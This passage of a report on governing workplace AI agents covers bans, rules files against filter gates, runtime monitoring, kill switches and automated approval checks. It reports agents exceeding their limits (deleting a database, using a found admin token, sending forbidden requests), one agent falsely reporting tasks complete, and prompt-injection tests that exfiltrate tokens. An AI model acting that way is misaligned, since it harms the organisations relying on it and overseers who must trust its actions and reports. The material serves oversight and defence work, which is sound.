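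A ban can prevent harm even if some people ignore it. Suppose 100 employees would use an agent if the company allowed it, and a ban stops 80 of them. The other 20 carry on through personal accounts, with no limits and no audit log. The ban lowers the total risk as long as each hidden agent is less than five times as dangerous as a managed one. If 50 carried on instead, the ban would raise the total risk if each hidden agent were more than twice as dangerous. This assumes that all 100 would use the managed version if they had it, which favours the case against bans.

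Neither number is in the surveys. For an agent with access to a mailbox, a fivefold difference seems quite possible, because the managed version could have narrow permissions and someone able to stop it. This argument does not support allowing agents without managing them.

### Personal agents

A ban on OpenClaw at least concerns a program that somebody has to install, but newer personal agents often run on the supplier's computers and act through whatever accounts the user connects. Parvez (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can reach a user's email, logins and calendar. Some agents can also report the notifications on a phone. An employee who connects one to manage family appointments may also give it work meetings, without intending to break any rule.

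These agents have spread quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, cites monitoring data from the company Jazz Security. Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks, helped by its launch inside ChatGPT. Each percentage is a share of companies, so one employee may be enough to add a large firm to the total, and the figures don't separate companies that had banned the agents from those that had no policy. They are still better evidence about agents than the surveys, because they are based on two named products' actual contact with company data.

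*Bring Your Own Agent* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how personal agents get into organisations. An employee may click "Allow" when the agent asks for access to a work account, save a work password in the agent's browser, or create a long-lived access key for it. An agent on the employee's laptop can also use much of what the laptop can access. None of these routes requires a request to the IT department. If the agent logs in with a saved password, the login looks like the employee's own. When companies began letting staff use their own phones for work, IT departments could at least enrol the phones, but they have nothing comparable to enrol when an agent runs on a supplier's server.

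The Hacker News concludes that "there's no stopping" employees from adopting AI agents, and recommends managed use, with controls based on each agent's identity. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a French guide for corporate security chiefs, also suggests that adoption by employees may be inevitable.

An employer can at least partly enforce a ban on AI agents, even among staff who have never read the policy, because it controls the systems that hold its data. Staff can connect an agent by clicking "Allow" only where the company lets them approve outside applications, and an administrator can switch that off. The company can also accept logins only from devices it manages, which would shut out most agents running on a supplier's computer. It can restrict access keys and let laptops run only approved programs.

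Such controls take skilled work to set up, which a firm of twenty people may not be able to spare, and they block harmless applications along with agents. They also cover only the company's own systems. During the DeepSeek episode, Korean firms could block the model on their own networks, but SK Telecom and LG Uplus could only advise staff not to use it on personal computers. An employer can't stop somebody from describing a work problem to an agent at home, but it can make it much harder for that agent to log in to the customer database and change something. Most of the added danger of an agent comes from that kind of access.

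### A rule, an instruction or a limit

A company can therefore put a restriction in three different places, and the same words of policy will have different effects in each.

| Where the restriction sits | Example | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for staff | "Keep OpenClaw off work devices" | Employees who know the rule and follow it | Someone ignores it or never hears of it |
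| A written instruction to the agent | "Don't delete anything unless the user asks" | The model's interpretation of the text | The model disregards it or applies it too widely |
| A limit in access, network or sandbox | An access token that can't delete data | Correct configuration | The harmful action falls inside the limit |

PocketOS relied on a written instruction, which did not protect its database. An experiment in October 2026 gives some idea of how often such instructions fail. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tested a *rules file*, a page of text that a coding agent reads along with its task. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, all with their approval prompts off.

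Three of the agents (all but Gemini CLI) faced four kinds of temptation. In the first, a service refused a request, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In the second, the agent's credential didn't work, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file, along with instructions for a destructive administrative command. In the third, material the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send its access token to another address. In the fourth, a file recommended installing an invented software package. Each agent tried five small projects per temptation under each of three conditions: no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of similar length. Across the three agents, that makes 15 runs per temptation in each condition.

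For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a *gate*, a filter between the agent and a mock service that used a list of forbidden requests and no AI model. Agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests, which all came from OpenCode. Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in their combined 60 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule given earlier, that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in twenty.

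In one run, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file, while trying to run a destructive command. In its final message, it noted that the rules file required a second person to confirm such a command. The model evidently had access to the rule, but the rule did not prevent the attempts.

The experiment can't show whether the rules file makes agents less likely to cross a boundary without a gate. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with the rules file and those with no file all had the gate for those three temptations. Only the neutral-file runs had no gate. In 7 of those 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the service, and the service refused the requests in 3 of those 7. The difference between three attempts and two is also far too small to mean anything.

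There is one hint that the file helped. Without it, OpenCode used the powerful credential it had found in all 5 runs of the second temptation. The file included a rule against using credentials not given for the task, and with it, no found credential reached the service in any of the 5 runs, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs of one agent are too few to establish an effect, but even a partial one would be valuable because using a found credential closely resembles what went wrong at PocketOS.

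Written instructions can also do harm. In a separate part of the study, all four agents did ordinary programming tasks, which Dhuri scored with tests the agents couldn't see. Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% without the rules file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file included an instruction to guard against processing the same request twice, with webhooks and payments as examples. Codex CLI added this safeguard to parts of the program where the task didn't call for it, and those parts then failed the tests. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete when it had passed fewer than half of the tests.

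Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tests, and accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the line was defensible. A better-written file might have avoided the problem. But one of the four agents interpreted the same file differently from the others, which matters to a company that writes one policy for several products. The gate would have blocked the same request whichever agent sent it.

The gate was so reliable partly because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance. A company can also list forbidden actions such as deleting a production database or sending data to an unknown address. It would struggle to list every way an agent might exceed its task, such as by renewing a subscription.

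## What can continuous monitoring see, and how fast can it act?

A company that can't list every forbidden action in advance can still watch what its agents do and step in when something looks wrong. To do that, it has to know which agents it has, tell them apart, record what they do, spot signs of trouble and respond. A gap in an early step weakens all the later ones.

### Knowing which agents exist

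OpenAI recommends an inventory that covers trials as well as finished deployments. Each entry gives the agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Filling this in is hard when any employee can create an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several incomplete lists, such as the agents in the company's code, the programs actually running and the credentials the company has issued. An agent that appears in the code but never runs does no harm, but a running program that holds a credential and appears nowhere in the code needs an explanation. (By August 2026 their own company had built software to search for agents this way, but its product did not yet use it.)

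The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to compare their register of agents with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any that aren't listed. Refusing access should help keep the register complete, because the owner of an unlisted agent soon finds that it doesn't work. But an agent that uses an employee's own login would still get in.

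Another reason to give every agent its own identity is that the logs would otherwise show only the employee. OpenAI wants records to distinguish the person who asked for the work, the program that does it and the task itself. At the start of a task, the agent receives a token that sets out the task's purpose and scope. It exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each valid for one system and for a short time. Investigators can then trace each request back to the task.

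### What the records show

An access gateway, which passes the agent's requests to other systems, records what the agent tried to do and on what authority. Security software on the device records the state of the machine and the agent at that moment. The harness, which handles the instructions and the model's output, can often show why the agent acted. Its record is probably the most revealing of the three, although the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

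*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, then sends its summary through an external email service. Suppose that one address on the team's list belongs to somebody outside the company. A record that met OpenAI's minimum might then look like this:

| What to record | Entry for this email |
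|---|---|
| Who started the task, which agent, which task | Product manager; feedback agent; "summarise March feedback for the team" |
| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised | Agent has read customer records; customer data policy, version 12 |
| Action and destination | Send email; address outside the company |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | No approval required; gateway allowed the email |
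| Result and effect | Email delivered with one attachment |
| Link to other security records | Session number that also appears in the database and mail logs |

### Harmless steps that add up to a leak

The problem in this record is that the agent read the customer database and then sent an email. Neither action breaks a rule about single actions, because the agent is allowed to read the database for the feedback it needs and to send email to share the summary.

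Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the whole sequence into account. They write a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path (everything the agent has done so far in the task), *s* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary access permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, so it gives the same answer whatever happened before.

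Their rule against data leaks needs a sensitivity label on each source of data. The monitor remembers the highest label the agent has touched during the task. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the score is that label divided by the top of the scale. All other actions score zero. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, with public web pages at 0 and customer records at 3:

| Agent's step | Rule on single actions | Highest label so far | Score under the sequence rule |
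|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a public product page | Allow | 0 | 0 |
| Emails a summary to an outside address | Allow | 0 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Reads customer records | Allow | 3 | 0, because nothing leaves |
| Emails a summary to the same outside address | Allow | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The rule on single actions treats the two emails the same. Under the sequence rule, a company that sets its alarm at 0.5 would be alerted to the second email but not the first. The monitor doesn't need to reread the log, because it only has to store one number.

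After the agent has read a customer record, every outside email it sends during that task scores 0.75, whether or not the email contains customer data. The summary, for example, might hold only totals. A customer-service agent reads customers' records and writes to those customers all day, so it would set off the alarm constantly. It would need a different rule, perhaps one that compares the recipient with the customer in the record.

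The leak could also involve two agents, one that reads the records and another that sends the email. Neither agent's actions would look suspicious alone, so the monitor would need the shared log of what both agents did.

Kaptein and colleagues also combine the scores of several policies into the probability that the action violates at least one, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. With ten policies that each give 0.1, the combined score is 0.65. They acknowledge that this could block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although two rules about outside email may cover the same risk, which would then be counted twice. The paper reports no experiments, and all three authors have ties to Kyvvu, which sells a system of this kind. Nobody has yet checked the scores against real violations, so Kyvvu's own product treats them as measures of severity.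 The 0.75 is therefore a reason to look at the action, but it can't be read as a 75% chance of a leak.

Other sequence rules count repetitions. In an example from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest fraud. A limit of $5,000 per transfer would allow all five.

A rule can also detect a missing step. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) attaches duties to permissions. For example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the security chief. The monitor sets a deadline for the notice and raises an alarm if it doesn't arrive in time.

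### How well such rules work

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested both rules that depend on earlier steps in a run and rules that don't. They used recorded runs of agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The recordings come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses prompt injection to try to divert agents from ordinary office tasks.

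In the email and calendar tasks, a rule that flagged any sending or sharing caught 42.5% of the successful attacks and flagged 15.2% of the harmless runs. A second rule flagged an email only if its recipient had not appeared earlier in the run in the user's contacts or similar records. It caught 39.2% of the attacks and flagged 10.9% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, ignoring payments to familiar payees lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0% and false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%.

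In these tests, adding history to the rules mainly reduced false alarms, but the rules also missed slightly more attacks. Both effects follow from the design, because the second rule is the first with an extra condition. A company that allows all outside email can use a history rule to catch leaks it would have missed, while one that flags all outside email can use it to save staff some unnecessary checks. The tests included only 46 harmless email runs and 25 harmless banking runs, but the history rules also removed 112 false alarms from 2,076 harmless runs by a wider range of models. The rules depend on trustworthy records, since an outsider who can plant false entries in the history can make them give the wrong result.

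If a company's agents carried out 1,000 harmless tasks a day and even the better email rule flagged 10.9% of them, checking the 109 alerts at five minutes each would take about nine hours. The rule would also miss most real leaks if it performed as it did in the benchmark. Real office work may differ considerably from the benchmark, so a company should first run a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have flagged, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend.

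Some violations, like the subscription renewal, depend on facts that appear in neither the action nor the history. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases. A monitor with access to the relevant facts about the organisation did substantially better on it than a content-only filter.

A company can also have an AI model search the records for problems that no rule covers. Kaptein and colleagues prefer fixed rules because they give the same answer each time, which lets an auditor reproduce a decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends combining automated analysis with human review. That seems sensible, since a fixed rule can't determine whether an unusual email fits the task.

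### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

Suppose the alarm is right and the feedback agent is emailing customer records to the wrong people. Ending its task stops the loop, so the model requests no more actions. But the mail service may have issued the agent a token that stays valid for another hour. If a second agent or an intruder has a copy of the token, they can keep sending email.

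Revoking the token makes the mail service refuse new requests, but it doesn't cancel messages already queued. The agent also keeps running and may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did when its own didn't work. A responder therefore needs to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel the queued messages, then find out which messages have already gone out.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch every time an agent asks permission to act, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next action, without waiting for a credential to expire. This works only for actions that go through the system. OpenAI recommends practising how to respond before giving agents broad autonomy, including a drill for an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

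### When harm is faster than detection

Whether monitoring prevents harm depends on how long the harm takes. Suppose a log entry takes 30 seconds to reach the monitor, which raises an alarm at once. The employee on call takes five minutes to notice the alarm, two minutes to understand it and 30 seconds to stop the agent, for a total of eight minutes. The table compares this with software that stops the agent as soon as the alarm goes off, and with somebody who reads the log the next morning.

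| Failure | Time until the harm is complete | Software stops it after 30 seconds | A person stops it after 8 minutes | Someone reads the log next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database, as at PocketOS | 9 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Emailing 1,000 customer records to the wrong people, one every 2 seconds | About 33 minutes | 15 emails sent | 240 emails sent | All 1,000 sent |
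| Entering duplicate invoices for a payment run in three days | 3 days | No money lost | No money lost | No money lost |

When harm builds up at a steady rate, the share that monitoring prevents is 1 − (time to stop the agent / time the harm takes). For the emails and the person on call, that is 1 − 480/2,000, or 76%. If stopping the agent takes longer than the harm does, monitoring prevents none of it.

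Checking the log daily may therefore be enough for the invoices, and live monitoring is most useful for failures that repeat or spread.

Monitoring can sometimes raise an alarm before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, covering actions such as deleting, paying and sending, on 1,931 successful attacks. A rule fired before the final harmful action in 52.4% of them, only at that action in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The early warnings came a median of one tool call ahead. The recordings have no timestamps, but a tool call often takes only seconds, so a person could rarely act on such a warning in time. Software could respond fast enough, since the policy check built by Joshi and colleagues took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary tests.

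But software that stops agents automatically needs accurate rules. The same five rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, which an automatic stop would have interrupted. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which cases a person should review, but not for blocking.

If an outside supplier runs a company's agent and provides only logs, the company can find a violation afterwards but cannot act in time to prevent it.

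### What the monitor misses

An organisation can monitor only the agents in its inventory. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, adds that staff may use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, so it mostly records what practitioners and researchers find difficult and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

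Listed agents can also do things that the monitor doesn't detect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that tools may operate outside the monitored boundary. A log might show that an agent sent a file to a translation service, but not where the service then sent it. Agents may also create other agents that their operators can't see. And if an agent writes and runs a script, the monitor may record only one step even though the script reads a database and sends an email. Running scripts in a sandbox that reports each operation would help.

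The opposite problem is too much information. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and carry a lot of context from step to step, so their logs are large. The Australian guidance describes much of this material as repetitive, loosely structured or of no use for oversight. Each system may also keep its own log, and somebody has to combine them. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an intruder uses a procurement agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made them, which delays detection.

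Failures can make the logs grow faster. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a person who is refused usually reads the error and stops, while an agent may retry repeatedly. Their system therefore keeps one entry for each kind of unrecognised action, however many times an agent attempts it.

Checking stored logs also takes a lot of computation. According to *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), existing systems either reread the whole record for every policy or need rules that a machine can check. Checking 1,000 runs against 20 policies by rereading would take 20,000 full readings. The paper proposes writing one summary per run and checking every policy against that. This could greatly reduce the computation, but because the summary is written before the policies are chosen, it may leave out information needed to check a later policy.

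Monitors also break without anyone noticing. A component that was supposed to verify Oswal and Cadeddu's records verified nothing for fifty days, while reporting throughout that it was ready. The system had treated the absence of errors as a sign of health. A company can guard against this by regularly staging a harmless violation and checking whether the alarm goes off. It should also keep the logs where its agents can't change them.

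### Recording agents means recording staff

An agent's log contains a lot of information about the person using the agent. An employee might ask an agent to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment, or to help word a complaint about a manager. The log may then hold the request, the emails the agent read and the times the employee was working. Some of those emails come from people who never chose to use an agent.

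Employees can reasonably object that a system meant to monitor software is now monitoring them. A manager could search its log for complaints or use it to measure how hard people work. The log is also a risk because it gathers sensitive material from many systems in one place.

The usual reply is that the company can record less. OpenAI says that useful evidence "does not require indiscriminate collection of content", and recommends keeping references and details of decisions while protecting private material. The audit record in Joshi and colleagues' system includes the names of attributes but not their values. Oswal and Cadeddu's system does the same for actions it doesn't recognise, so an entry might show that an email had a recipient and a subject, but not what they were.

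Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. One would hold the details of actions and decisions, which auditors could consult routinely. The other would hold the content, under stricter controls, and be available only for investigating incidents.

This reply works quite well for the customer records example. The sequence rule can check the sensitivity label and whether the address is outside the company without the text of the email or the employee's prompt. But somebody investigating the alarm would have to read the email to find out whether it contained customer data, and a company that had kept no content might never know what it had leaked.

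Official Australian guidance, however, tells organisations to monitor user prompts and the agent's memory and internal reasoning, as well as its actions. These records could help explain an unfamiliar failure, but they include the material that staff have most reason to worry about. Recording all of it seems excessive for an agent that drafts routine documents. It is easier to justify when an agent can move money or change medical records, especially if the company deletes the content after a short period.

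Removing content doesn't make the records anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user even when the agent's identifier does not. A company's records also have to name the person who started each task, to show who authorised the work. Staff therefore also need limits on who can open the logs and how they can be used, such as a ban on using them to assess performance. Without such limits, employees with something private to ask may turn to an agent on a personal account, which the company can't monitor.

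## Can people or automated checks stop a harmful action before it runs?

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching a log to stop it. Only a check before the action, by a person or by software, can prevent harm that fast. Anthropic compared the two kinds of check in August 2026, when it was about to make the software check the default.

### An experiment with one dangerous command

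Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

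The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Testers also added very little to the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

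Developers protecting their own live database would probably read prompts more carefully than paid testers. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic sells the product, and its account of the experiment gives no false positive rate, although a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But real developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the check, and it's hard to believe that a stake in the code makes that much difference.

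Records of real use also suggest inattention, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting, so they do push back when they see a whole plan. The high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

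Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions at random. People who keep manual approval may work on riskier systems, which would raise their figure however well they reviewed. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

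### Why people stop reading prompts

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention as requests pile up. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. Both predate AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. Both findings apply to a developer who has to answer an agent's prompts in the middle of a project.

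For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then asked 107 others how they handle permission requests. One practitioner complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." Of the 107, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favourably, so the true figures are probably worse. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. It is sensible to focus on requests that look risky, but this fails when a dangerous command looks routine.

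Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely to do this than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Training developers on the risks therefore probably wouldn't help much.

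Approval rates can also rise over months of reviewing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects in 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period.

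The agents improved that year, so some of the increase in approval may reflect deserved trust. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, nobody can tell how much of the increase was a mistake.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions. The prompts described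 each action in plain language, and 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue. A traveller might welcome several of the extra actions (88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight), so the result may understate how well people spot what they don't want.

A second group in Yan's experiment received prompts only for the ten actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven that went too far. People still approved 46% of those seven. Receiving fewer prompts did not make them stricter than the group asked to approve every action. The prompts carried no warning or recommendation, so participants weren't overruling advice, but the result still casts doubt on any design in which software finds the questionable cases and a person decides them.

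### How an automated check decides

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder, but a separate AI model examines most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could sway the decision, and whatever the agent has read, because that might contain injected instructions. The model first answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. An action flagged both times doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After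 three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. This is probably a good trade for most users, because people would soon turn off a check that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

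The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to compare designs for the check, which tends to make the final result look better than it would on new cases.

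In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but mistook a vaguely relevant request for the user's permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier code proposal, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. It reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The check denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, warn that testers had misled the check and that it offers no guarantees.

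Results on prompt injection are harder to read. In the Trajectory Labs tests mentioned earlier, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode on, but hardly any had succeeded with the checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's product gives a better idea of what a check can add, since its check cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. (OpenAI released a new version of the check shortly before Anthropic published these figures.)

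### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a far worse result in an independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or limits were not. The tasks involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Auto mode failed to block 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

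Only a small part of the gap comes from actions the check doesn't examine. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows by design. Ji and colleagues counted the unauthorised edits as misses, which is fair to a user who only cares whether the wrong thing got changed. But among the 160 actions it did examine, the check still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

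The choice of tasks matters more. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions a person had recognised as out of bounds, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the request vague about which was which. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, reports that the check missed 94.4% of violations when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. A mass deletion looks dangerous even to a reader who knows nothing about the task, while deleting one wrong file does not.

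The best explanation so far comes from a November retest on the same tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check approved 54% of out-of-bounds actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%.

They then looked at why each action was forbidden. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from certain experiments, and the agent proposes deleting some that belong to a colleague. The answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted, but that limit isn't in the request. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so even a flawless check could have caught them only by guesswork.

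When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request specifying whose files the agent could touch, in which environment and for which component, the same checks missed far fewer forbidden actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell to 8%, and the rates for the other two fell to between 20% and 26%. The checks also blocked fewer harmless actions. The agents behaved better too, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the extra sentence.

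Stronger models did not have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many harmful actions as before when they used a better model from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

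The tests of Claude Code's check line up as follows:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Overeager actions that a person had noticed | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks, including actions the check skips | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks, only actions the check examines | 70.3% |
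| Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks, original requests | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same actions, with the limits stated | 8% |

The last two rows rest on only 24 actions, and the check isn't consistent. In three runs on those actions with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16. Yang and colleagues also took their extra sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas an employee writing a request in a hurry will leave things out. Even so, an automated check's false negative rate clearly depends on how well someone has told it what the agent may do. A deployer can improve those instructions, for example by adding a standing rule that agents may delete only their own user's files.

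Clear limits don't help if the check can't tell what a command will do. A command called "clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a check that runs each command in a sandbox, records what changes, and keeps the result only if a model approves of the effects. On tasks with harm hidden this way, harmful outcomes fell to 7.8%, against 35.3% or more for six existing systems, and the check blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of the tasks. The method works for files, which the sandbox can restore, but it couldn't recall an email or a payment.

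People face the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had approved everything in advance. But in 31 cases the approval prompt showed the command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even a user who read it carefully may not have known what they were approving.

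### Most blocks are false alarms

If an organisation's agents took 10,000 actions and 10 of them were dangerous, auto mode would catch about 8 and miss about 2 at the March rates. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%), so only about 8 of its 48 blocks, or one in six, would stop a dangerous action.

In general, if *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are true alarms is

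*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

The result depends heavily on *d*, which nobody knows:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | True alarms among all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The two error rates come from different datasets, one of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff and one of 52 selected incidents, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. Neither rate should be combined with the stress test results. A false positive rate of 31.9% would mean blocking almost 3,200 of every 10,000 harmless actions.

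False alarms from an automated check do less damage than they would with a human reviewer, because the agent usually tries another way. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The check approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, people would have faced 720 prompts.

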